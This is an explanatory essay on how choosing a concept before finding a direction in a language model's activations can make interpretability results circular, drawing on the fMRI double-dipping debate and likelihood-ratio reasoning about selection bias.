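# Circularity in interpretability when concepts are chosen before directions are found

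## Concepts, directions and the order in which they are found

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. A large language model computes with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers search those numbers for traces of concepts people have words for, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a film review is kind. Very often they choose the concept first, gather examples of it, and then look for a direction inside the network that separates the examples, which they usually find. How much this reveals about the network is open to dispute, because the researcher chose the concept, the examples and often the place to look, and the result may only reflect those choices. Neuroscientists had the same dispute over brain scans, and they call such an analysis circular and its best-known form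 double dipping.

### Activations and the unembedding

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has an activation, which is a vector of *d* numbers. In GPT-2 small, *d* is 768, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the 768 numbers.

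The vector that leaves the last layer has a fixed job. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the vector a model computes from a context x, and γ(y) for a second vector, the unembedding vector, which the model stores for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

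The product λ(x)ᵀγ(y) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives each token a score called its logit. The exponential then makes the scores positive, and rescaling makes them sum to one.

A direction can lie in either of two spaces. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") lies in the unembedding space, which contains the vectors for output words, while the difference between the activations for "She is the" and "He is the" lies in the activation space. The output probabilities depend only on inner products between vectors from the two spaces. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, would leave all the probabilities unchanged but change the angles between the unembedding vectors. The model's behaviour therefore does not determine the angle between two concept directions, so it cannot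 by itself show that two concepts are at right angles.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single gender vector could be added or subtracted. This regularity depended a good deal on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, one set of word vectors, had an accuracy of 75% on analogy puzzles of this kind but below 30% on a larger collection of them.

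The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal spaces. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022. Lee and colleagues count five papers that used it by the end of that year and 612 by the end of 2025. Most of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

### A worked case: positive sentiment

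Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) chose the concept "positive sentiment" in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Their study is careful enough to serve as a good example of choosing a concept before finding a direction.

After naming the concept, the researcher needs a contrast set, made up of examples that have the concept and examples that lack it but are otherwise as similar as possible. Tigges and colleagues wrote a template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", and filled both gaps with either positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). They used 85 adjectives, 55 for fitting and 30 for testing, and eight verbs. The researcher runs the model on each sentence, records the activation at the adjective, and uses a formula to compute a direction from the two sets of activations.

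Each direction belongs to one layer, so the researcher repeats the calculation at every layer and decides which result to report. To test a direction, Tigges and colleagues paired each prompt with a counterpart of opposite sentiment. While the model ran on the prompt, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along the direction with the value from the counterpart. With a direction computed from simple averages, this reversed the model's answer in 81.8% of cases on prompts with unseen adjectives and 17.4% on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With a random direction, the figures were 0.0% and 0.6%. All these numbers come from one model, pythia-1.4b, and each is the best result across its layers.

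In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe finding directions for concepts chosen in advance as identifying network components for given roles. They note that because the role is chosen first, a probe can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for.

### Three formulas for a direction

The simplest formula is the difference of means. Write μ₊ for the average activation of the examples with the concept and μ₋ for the average of those without it. The direction is

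v = μ₊ − μ₋.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the concept's label from the activation h. The usual kind is logistic:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b))).

Here p(h) is the estimated probability that the example has the concept. A fitting routine adjusts the weights w and the constant b to match these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The direction is w, usually scaled to length one.

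Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936, starts from the difference of means and corrects it for the way the examples scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The direction w maximizes the gap between the two class averages relative to the spread within each class. If the spread is the same in all directions, correcting for it leaves the direction unchanged, which is why *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) treats the difference of means as a special case of discriminant analysis.

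Different methods can find quite different directions for the same concept, as an invented example shows. Suppose activations have two coordinates, averaging (2, 0) for positive words and (0, 0) for negative words. Within each group, both coordinates follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because some unrelated property of the words affects both. The difference of means points along the first coordinate, and a threshold halfway between the averages sorts 84% of words correctly. Discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away, and sorts 95% correctly. It does better because the second coordinate, though uninformative about sentiment on its own, can be used to cancel some of the noise in the first.

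The tilted direction is the better classifier, but it is wrong as an account of how activations move when sentiment changes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested this on image networks, where they could insert a concept such as a printed timestamp into a picture and see exactly how the activations shifted. At every layer they examined, the weights of trained classifiers better separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it, but the difference of means was closer to the true shift.

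Logistic probes tend to find directions similar to those from discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that the two directions coincide given unlimited data and the same scatter in both groups. With limited data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, an unregularised logistic fit instead moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, so a few borderline examples can determine the direction. Unlike the difference of means, a probe also has settings for the researcher to choose, such as the strength of regularisation.

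*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a more basic mismatch. A difference of means is a displacement that can be added to an activation, while a probe's weights are a rule for reading one. They are easy to confuse because both are stored as *d* numbers, but they respond differently to a change of units. If one coordinate of the activations were recorded in units ten times smaller, its entry in the displacement would grow tenfold, and its entry in the probe would have to shrink tenfold to give the same prediction. Comparing the two by angle therefore assumes a choice of units that neither formula supplies.

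For sentiment, the choice of formula hardly changed the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.991 between the logistic direction and the difference of means (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). They took this, and similar results from three other methods, as a sign that all the methods had found noisy versions of one direction. The choice of formula can matter more for truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions on true and false statements about cities, then added them to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.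 In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55 respectively.

### Finding directions first

One can also work in the opposite order. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The W's are directions, the x's measure how strongly each is present in a given activation, and training pushes most of the x's to zero. Training uses no labels for sentiment or any other concept. Afterwards, a researcher looks at the texts on which a given x is large and writes a label for that direction. Templeton and colleagues found the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge this way in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they amplified it, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. The label depends on human judgement, but the autoencoder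 found the direction before anyone named it.

A study is concept-first rather than direction-first if the concept shaped the data, whether or not the method used labels. Two of the methods that Tigges and colleagues tried, clustering and principal component analysis, don't use labels, but the researchers applied them only to strongly positive and strongly negative adjectives. A method that looks for the largest split in such a collection will probably find the one between positive and negative words.

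### Three claims that one experiment may seem to support

Papers on concept directions make claims of different strengths, often in the same paragraph. The weakest is that the concept can be *read off* linearly. Lee and colleagues make this testable by specifying a model, layer, concept and dataset, and changing any of these makes it a new claim. The claim holds if some linear function of the activations predicts the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance.

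Reading a concept accurately from a direction with a probe does not show that the network *uses* that direction to produce its output. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after the original model is finished, so the model's own task is no longer part of the experiment. He cites work in which a probe recovered a property from a network even though the property was useless for the task the network was trained on. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, such as swapping activations in the sentiment study.

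The boldest claim is the *general* one, that concepts as such are linear. The strong version, that every concept is linear, already has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and a type of recurrent network stores the position of a token in a way that no single direction captures. The weak version is that some concepts are linear. Lee and colleagues object that this version can hardly be refuted, since a defender can always reply that a nonlinear concept was not one of the "some". Even a good study of sentiment tests the general claim on only one hand-picked concept.

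### What could have come out otherwise

Part of the sentiment result was certain before the experiment began. If two groups of activations have different means, the group labelled positive must score higher on average along the difference of means, because the gap equals (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(μ₊ − μ₋), a sum of squares. The same would be true if the adjectives had been assigned to the groups at random. The Treebank results were not guaranteed in this way, because a direction computed from a few adjectives in a fixed template might have had no effect on sentences from real film reviews.

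Other parts are harder to classify. Reporting the best layer biases the results upward by an unknown amount. Tigges and colleagues also dropped the 17% of Treebank phrases that pythia-1.4b misclassified. This is sensible for studying how the model gets its right answers, but it changes which phrases the result describes.

The choice of concept can also determine whether probing finds a linear representation. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on Othello move sequences. Linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. If they had tested only the colour labels, which are the natural human description, they would have reported that the network did not represent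 the board linearly.

The choice of examples can also affect the results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in two open models, using short stories the models had written, then tested whether the main axes of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of the emotion words. The match with pleasantness was strong whichever model wrote the stories, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. For the same two networks, the match with arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) peaked at 0.17 and 0.21 on one model's stories and at 0.45 and 0.41 on the other's.

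When a researcher chooses a concept before finding a direction for it, the result mixes findings that depend on the network with findings the procedure would have produced from almost any network. Interpreting the result requires working out which parts could have come out differently, given how the researcher chose the concept and the data.

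## The double-dipping debate in neuroimaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in the brain, an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner records it in small cubes called voxels. A single image has between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, and the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*). Almost any task engages most of the brain, so researchers usually study a contrast, the difference in a voxel's activity between two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at objects. They often average over a region of interest, a set of voxels analysed together. They can define the region by anatomy or include every voxel whose contrast exceeds a threshold.

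A region defined by a contrast is like a concept direction in that both are sets of weights that a researcher computes from examples of a chosen category. A direction gives each coordinate of the activation its own weight, while a region gives each voxel a weight of 1 (inside) or 0 (outside). A network normally produces the same activation every time it is given the same sentence, so the chance variation comes from which sentences the researcher happened to use, whereas a brain scan also has measurement noise.

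### What makes an analysis circular

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. In the extreme case, the assumptions alone determine the results. More often, the results reflect the data but are biased towards what the researcher assumed.

Selection is a common cause of circular analysis. A researcher uses an assumption to pick out part of the data and then analyses that part. Weighting and sorting the data can also make an analysis circular. To demonstrate the effect of sorting, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave 500 simulated neurons random responses to seven stimuli, then grouped the neurons by which idealised response curve each fitted best. The group averages appeared to show strong and highly significant preferences for particular stimuli, although no neuron had any.

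Double dipping means using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it. It is harmless under one condition, independence under the null. Write T for the test result. The condition is

P(T | selected, no effect) = P(T | no effect).

If an effect does not exist, the way voxels were selected should not help predict the result of a test for that effect. Suppose a researcher selects voxels that responded more to faces than to objects, then tests whether those voxels prefer faces. Each measurement is a true response plus noise, so the voxels were selected partly because their noise happened to favor faces. If the test uses the same scans, the same noise biases the result toward faces. New scans have different noise, so on average the test reflects only the true response.

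Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish this distortion from selective reporting, in which each result is accurate but the researcher has chosen which results to show. They compare selective reporting to choosing which photographs go into a report, and distortion to retouching them (though they stress that most circular analysis is inadvertent). Their paper deals with distortion. They write that selective reporting also deserves a debate but may have no solution.

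### Noise that decodes at over 90%

Their first demonstration began with real scans of people looking at pictures of objects from several categories and judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, revealed the picture's category and which judgement the person was making.

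They used all the scanning runs to select every voxel in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001, and only then split the data. They computed an average pattern for each condition from the odd-numbered runs and matched each pattern from the even-numbered runs to the average it most resembled. The matches were correct over 90% of the time for both category and judgement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

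The analysis gave equivalent results when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. The selection kept voxels in which the noise happened to favour the same conditions in odd and even runs, so the two halves of the data were no longer independent when the researchers separated them. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant. The judgement result was therefore an artefact and the category result was real but exaggerated, though the two had looked equally strong.

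Reporting only a language model's best layer, as in the sentiment study, is a milder form of this mistake because a model has only dozens of layers to choose from, while a brain region may have thousands of voxels.

### A real region with a false effect

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a strict threshold solves the problem, since it ensures that the selected region is truly active. They simulated a small brain of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels, made a block of 100 voxels equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in conditions C and D, and then added noise. They searched for the region with the contrast A − D, using a threshold that properly corrected for the number of voxels tested, and found the block.

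They then averaged over the region they had found and tested whether it responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a sound test would give a false positive in about 5 of 100 runs at p < 0.05 and 1 of 100 at p < 0.01, but this test gave 20 and 9. The false positives came from the edges of the region, where noise could determine whether a voxel was included. Positive noise in condition A made inclusion more likely. Defining the region from independent data produced no such bias. Correcting for multiple tests therefore supports the claim that there is activity somewhere in the brain, but it doesn't remove the bias from later measurements of the selected region from the same data.

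To find out how common such analyses were, Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined every fMRI paper published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that was not independent of its selection, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They do not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because they counted papers whose main claims did not depend on such an analysis and could not measure the size of the distortions.

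### Selecting on one contrast and testing another

A researcher might try to avoid splitting the data by selecting voxels on one contrast and testing them on another. For example, they might keep the voxels that respond strongly to conditions A and B together (A + B), then test whether those voxels respond differently to the two conditions (A − B). The weights of these contrasts, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, meaning their inner product is zero.

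Orthogonal weights do not guarantee independent results, however. Suppose the researcher averages n_A measurements of A and n_B of B, and each measurement has independent noise with variance σ². The noise in the two contrasts then has covariance

σ²(1/n_A − 1/n_B),

which is zero only when the two conditions have equal amounts of data. With 40 measurements of A and 10 of B, the correlation between the noise in A + B and the noise in A − B is −0.6. The average for B is much noisier, so a voxel with an unusually high sum probably owes it to lucky noise in B. Selecting such voxels makes B look stronger than A even if they are equal. Kriegeskorte and colleagues confirmed this kind of bias in a simulation with 200,000 random time courses, keeping the 1% with the highest sums. A balanced design produced no bias and an unbalanced one did. A balanced design with noise that persisted from one moment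 to the next also produced a bias.

### A policy for noncircular analysis

Kriegeskorte and colleagues propose that researchers work through the following steps.

1. Decide whether selection is necessary. Testing every voxel and correcting for the number of tests avoids it altogether.
2. If a region is necessary, ask whether the results would be independent of the selection if there were no effect. A region drawn from anatomy alone meets this condition. A region drawn from the same scans needs an explicit demonstration, and if the demonstration succeeds, the analysis should use all the data.
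3. Otherwise, divide the data, define the region on one part and measure it on the other. The noise in the parts must be independent. Odd and even scanning runs are suitable, but alternate images from one run are not, because noise carries over from each image to the next. Cross-validation, which gives every part a turn as the test set, makes better use of the data, but the researcher has to repeat the selection in every round.
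4. If the data cannot be divided, model what the selection does to the results, for example by simulation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no fMRI study that had done this.
5. As a last resort, publish the biased results with a visible mark on every comparison that the selection affects.

The policy requires researchers to show that the selection cannot have biased the result. Being unable to think of a way it could have is not enough. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also advise running the whole analysis on random data. If an effect appears, something is wrong, but finding no effect does not prove that the analysis is sound.

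### Correlations higher than the measurements allow

Vul, Harris, Winkielman and Pashler came to the problem from a different direction. They had noticed that studies of emotion and personality were reporting extraordinary correlations between brain activity and questionnaire scores. One study, for example, reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of one brain area to angry speech. Measurement error should have made such figures very rare. If two measures are imperfect, the correlation one can expect to observe is

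r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where a measure's reliability is how well it agrees with itself on repetition. From earlier work, Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and that of voxel measurements at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship would then produce an expected correlation of only about 0.75 (they give 0.74).

They collected 55 articles reporting 274 significant correlations of this type and asked the researchers how they had computed the correlations. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had computed a separate correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these studies.

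The threshold alone is enough to produce high figures. For n subjects, a correlation r corresponds to the test statistic t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). Solving for r gives the smallest correlation that can pass a threshold t*:

r_min = t* / √(t*² + n − 2).

With ten subjects and a one-sided threshold of p < 0.01, t* is 2.90 and r_min is 0.72.

| Subjects | Smallest r that passes at p < 0.01 | Smallest r that passes at p < 0.001 |
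|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

A study of ten people with a threshold of p < 0.001 can only select voxels with observed correlations of 0.85 or more, whether the true correlation is 0, 0.3 or 0.6. That minimum is above the ceiling that the reliabilities imply. The size of the reported correlation in such a study depends mostly on the threshold and the number of subjects, and very little on the brain.

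Vul and colleagues simulated the same procedure with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. About 100 voxels pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance. Averaging them raises the correlation to nearly 1, because the voxels share a chance resemblance to the questionnaire scores while the rest of their noise tends to cancel. The resulting scatterplot has a neat line of points and no obvious outliers. They also found a correlation of −0.87 between temperature readings at a weather station in Alaska and a set of stocks they had picked from 3,315 candidates, using ten days of prices.

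Selection can also create patterns that seem too specific to be accidental. In one study of jealousy, activity in the insula correlated with jealousy scores at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in part of the temporal lobe correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the insula location for its correlation in men and the temporal lobe location for its correlation in women. This biased the two high correlations but not the two low ones, so random data could have produced the whole apparent difference between the sexes.

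### The replies

Vul and colleagues first circulated their paper under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the response was heated. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) objected that the paper misdescribed the studies. They argued that researchers who correlate every voxel with a questionnaire score perform one test, and that this is a valid way to find regions with reliable correlations. The figure they report afterwards describes the region and is not a further test. Lieberman and colleagues also argued that the survey could not have revealed a two-step inference, because its questions were about how researchers had plotted their data.

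Others agreed that the charge went too far. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) thought that it cast unjustified suspicion on sound statistical methods and that the valid points in the argument were already known in the field. In *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Lazar (2009) described the phenomenon as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor specific to fMRI.

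In *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, Lindquist and Gelman found merit on both sides. They were persuaded by Lieberman, Berkman and Wager's argument that few of the surveyed studies had tested the same effect twice. The commentary discloses that Lindquist collaborates with Wager. If a study properly corrected for the number of voxels, its finding that a correlation exists still holds. But the reported size of that correlation is "radically inflated", and readers are likely to take it at face value.

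The disagreement was partly about the purpose of the studies. Several critics of Vul and colleagues held that the studies aimed to find whether and where a correlation exists, so its size was secondary. Vul and colleagues had already argued that a correlation's size is what makes it interesting. A correlation of 0.96 accounts for 92% of the differences between people in proneness to anxiety, whereas a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% and might arise because anxious people drink more coffee, which affects blood flow. Lindquist and Gelman add that, with enough subjects, correlations over most of the brain would probably differ significantly from zero. If so, showing that a correlation is not exactly zero tells us little, which weakens the critics' defence of the studies.

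The defence also requires researchers to correct properly for multiple tests, and some had not. Several studies, citing an earlier paper by Forman and colleagues, accepted any cluster of ten adjacent voxels that each passed p < 0.005. Vul and colleagues simulated this rule with the scanner settings of one well-known study of social rejection and found that pure noise would produce such a cluster nearly every time. A safe rule would have required 41 voxels. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, they treated this in their later reply to the commentaries as a separate and much more serious error, but one known to affect only two papers.

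### What the researchers agreed on

In 2010, five participants in the debate, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols, Poldrack and Vul, wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. Each answered fourteen questions in at most 100 words per question, and they then drafted answers that all five could accept. They agreed that circular analysis was a real problem in their field, and that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. They also agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of the size of an effect, and that inference from them is never acceptable. None of them wanted to discourage exploring data, provided that researchers present it as exploration.

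Kriegeskorte and Vul said a paper should never print circular estimates, but Nichols would allow them if the paper labelled them clearly and had detected the effect by a valid method. Poldrack wanted non-circular estimates printed beside them, and gave as an example a 2009 paper he wrote with Jeanette Mumford. In *The A Team Sets fMRI to Rights*, the blogger Neuroskeptic admitted to having published plots of circular estimates without a warning and called the practice routine.

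Nichols also doubted that every study needs to report an unbiased effect size. "Life is too short and research budgets too limited to require double experiments," he wrote, so researchers must choose between locating an effect and measuring it. He also thought that splitting each person's scans in half is a weaker remedy than it seems, because each person's peculiarities appear in both halves. The agreed answer in the joint paper is that separate runs from the same people are enough for a conclusion about those people, but a conclusion about the population needs different people. By the same reasoning, new sentences can support a claim about one language model, but a claim about language models in general needs other models.

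It is harder to say how common the error is today. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' count covers only 2008, and Vul was guessing when he said in the joint paper that a third to a half of fMRI papers contained at least a slight distortion. Some recent studies follow the advice. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (2026) defined the region for each participant from everyone else's scans, then measured that participant's response in it. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) searched half of its data for brain areas whose volume tracked political attitudes. After correcting for multiple tests, it found a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. It publicly registered this correlation as a prediction before analysing the other half of the data, where the correlation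 did not replicate.

### Choosing the category first

An earlier argument in neuroimaging, about functional localizers, is the closest parallel to choosing a concept and then finding a direction for it. A functional localizer is a short scan that finds a brain region by its response. To study the fusiform face area, for example, a researcher first shows each person faces and objects and marks the patch of the fusiform gyrus that responds more to faces. The researcher then tests hypotheses about that patch in separate scans.

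Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended functional localizers, which use separate scans to find a region of interest in each person's brain. The location of such regions varies from person to person, so a fixed set of coordinates blurs each region with its neighbours. Testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels also makes small effects detectable. For example, two laboratories found that a region responding to bodies was slightly more active when people saw body parts from someone else's viewpoint than from their own. A whole-brain analysis of twelve people could not detect this difference. Using separate scans also avoids what Saxe and colleagues call "voxel-sniffing", which means searching near the expected location for the voxel that best shows the predicted effect, then presenting its response as support for the prediction.

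Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that the separate localizer scan is sometimes unnecessary and can lead to a biased and overly constrained account of what brain regions do. They regard a localizer as part of a larger experiment, run separately. For example, a researcher studying how attention affects the face area could find the area by showing faces and objects, then run the main experiment with faces alone. The complete experiment would show both faces and objects, each with and without attention. The researcher could then test whether the preference for faces itself depends on attention, and whether a similar effect occurs somewhere the localizer would have missed. Replying to Saxe and colleagues, Friston and Henson (2006) predicted in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* that only the practice of imaging would resolve the matter.

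A localizer with separate scans avoids double dipping and gives an undistorted measurement of how strongly a region prefers faces to objects. But it cannot show that "face" was the right category to look for, or find regions that respond to categories nobody thought to test. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' terms, this limitation is closer to selective reporting than to distortion. They acknowledge that some selective reporting remains even in a whole-brain analysis, because the researcher's preconceptions still determine which conditions and contrasts the experiment includes.

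In a partial answer, Saxe and colleagues argued that researchers can use a category to find a region without committing to the belief that the region is specialised for it, and that later measurements can count against that belief. They cited Jiang and Kanwisher, who used localizers to find areas in the frontal and parietal lobes and then found that these areas were active across a wide range of tasks. Jiang and Kanwisher concluded that the areas were not distinct functional units, even though the localizers had picked them out reliably.

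## When a chosen concept yields independent evidence

A study is circular when the researcher's choices would have produced the reported result whether or not the claim about the network was true. Choosing a concept first is not enough to make it circular. A neuroscientist who chooses the category "face" in advance, locates a face region in one scan and measures it in another still gets an unbiased measurement.

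### A likelihood ratio for selected results

Write H for a hypothesis about the network, R for the result a researcher reports, and S for the selection procedure, meaning the rules by which the researcher kept concepts, examples, layers or directions. R supports H to the degree that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(R | H, S) / P(R | not-H, S).

The numerator is the probability of the result R if the hypothesis H is true, and the denominator is its probability if H is false, both given the selection procedure S. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give the standard rule that the odds on H after the result are the odds before it multiplied by this likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, while a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If both probabilities are close to 1, the procedure would have produced R whether or not H is true, so R only restates S.

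The neuroscientists' condition, independence under the null, concerns only the denominator of the ratio. It ensures that selection has not made a false positive more likely. A study can meet this condition and still provide weak evidence, for example if it tested so few sentences that it would usually miss a real effect.

S must include the selection rule but not the result. If "the probe scored 93%" were part of S, R would be certain under every hypothesis and so could not be evidence for one over another. Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line. Elliott Sober has argued that we learn nothing about design from observing a universe suited to life, because a selection effect limits what we can observe. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) replies that the same reasoning would rule out plainly correct everyday inferences, and that Sober's mistake is in what he treats as background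 when calculating the likelihoods.

The alternative, not-H, needs to be specified as carefully as H. A probe's success might strongly favour "this layer carries information about sentiment" over "this layer carries no relevant information" without favouring it over "this layer carries information about film genre".

### Why choosing the question is not circular

Suppose Marsha measures her desk with a tape and concludes that it is 150 centimetres long, give or take one. She built the conclusion to fit the reading, and she would have reported some length whatever the reading was. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) takes this example from two critics and distinguishes two probabilities. The probability that the procedure yields some conclusion or other is 1 by definition. The probability that it yields a false conclusion is very low for a careful person with a good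 tape, and only a high probability of a false conclusion would count against her.

A difference of means yields a direction for any two groups with different averages. But choosing the concept "is in French" does not guarantee that the direction will separate new sentences by language, or that moving activations along it will change the language of the output. Concepts chosen in advance sometimes fail these tests, as the colour labels did in the Othello network.

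### Where selection enters

Researchers can select the concepts, the examples, the layer or direction, and the measure of success, and each kind of selection distorts a different claim.

Suppose a researcher tries many concepts, keeps those whose probe exceeds 90% accuracy, and reports that every concept studied exceeds 90%. As long as at least one concept passes, the report will be true whether the network represents nearly all concepts linearly or hardly any, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1. The report omits the number of candidates, which would have been informative, since keeping 55 of 60 concepts suggests a very different network from keeping 6 of 60.

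A list chosen this way biases the general claim that concepts are linear. Whether it also biases claims about single concepts depends on the selection rule. If the researcher picked concepts because they were interesting, without looking at accuracy, the selection doesn't bias any concept's accuracy figure. The 90% rule makes those figures too high. A concept with a true accuracy of 88%, tested on 100 items, will score above 90% about 23% of the time, and the paper will report it only in those cases. Retested on 100 new items, it would average 88%.

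The choice of examples mainly affects which concept a direction can be said to represent. If all the positive reviews are of comedies and all the negative ones are of horror films, the direction may track genre rather than sentiment, but the two groups of activations are still linearly separable. Removing examples after running the probe is riskier. If a probe classifies 160 of 200 sentences correctly and the researcher then discards half of the 40 errors as ambiguous, accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. Discarding half the errors of a probe that merely guesses would raise its accuracy from 50% to 67%. Excluding sentences before anyone runs the probe narrows the range of sentences the result covers, but doesn't undermine the result for those that remain.

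For layers, the size of the bias is easy to calculate. Suppose a network has 32 layers, none of which carries any information about the concept, so that every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. The researcher tests each probe on 100 items that played no part in training it. At a single layer, the number of correct answers averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the best layer is

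50 + 2.07 × 5 ≈ 60%.

| Layers tried | Expected best score, 100 items | Expected best score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 58% | 52.6% |
| 32 | 60% | 53.3% |
| 80 | 62% | 53.8% |

In a real model, each layer passes most of its contents to the next, so the layers' scores are correlated, which reduces the bias. If the scores of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score among 32 layers would be 50 + 2.07 × 5 × √0.2, or about 54.6%.

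The likelihood ratio measures how much the search weakens the evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that one layer has a true accuracy of 60% and the others are at 50%, and let not-H be the hypothesis that all of them are at 50%. If the researcher named that layer beforehand, a score of at least 60% has a probability of 0.54 under H and 0.028 under not-H, a ratio of 19. If the researcher instead reports the best of 32 independent layers, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.60, and the ratio falls to 1.35.

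Choosing the best layer therefore biases the reported accuracy and, to a lesser extent, the claim about where in the network the information is. The researcher can still claim that some layer carries the information if the best score is higher than the best of 32 layers would be expected to reach by chance. A best score of 66% would still be good evidence, because the best of 32 would score that high by chance less than 3% of the time, though 66% would probably overstate the layer's true accuracy. In the sentiment study, random directions were tested with the same choice of layers and had almost no effect, so that choice cannot explain the sentiment direction's success.

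Researchers can also choose the measure of success after seeing the results. They can score a direction by its accuracy on labels, its angle to another direction, or its effect on the output, and then report whichever looks best. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, a later essay by Mayo, discusses a similar practice called fairness hacking, in which someone tries different definitions of fairness until a system appears to discriminate or appears not to. Choosing a measure this way biases the conclusion that a method "works", but it doesn't make the individual measurements any worse. If Marks and Tegmark had reported only classification accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B, their two truth directions would have looked equally good.

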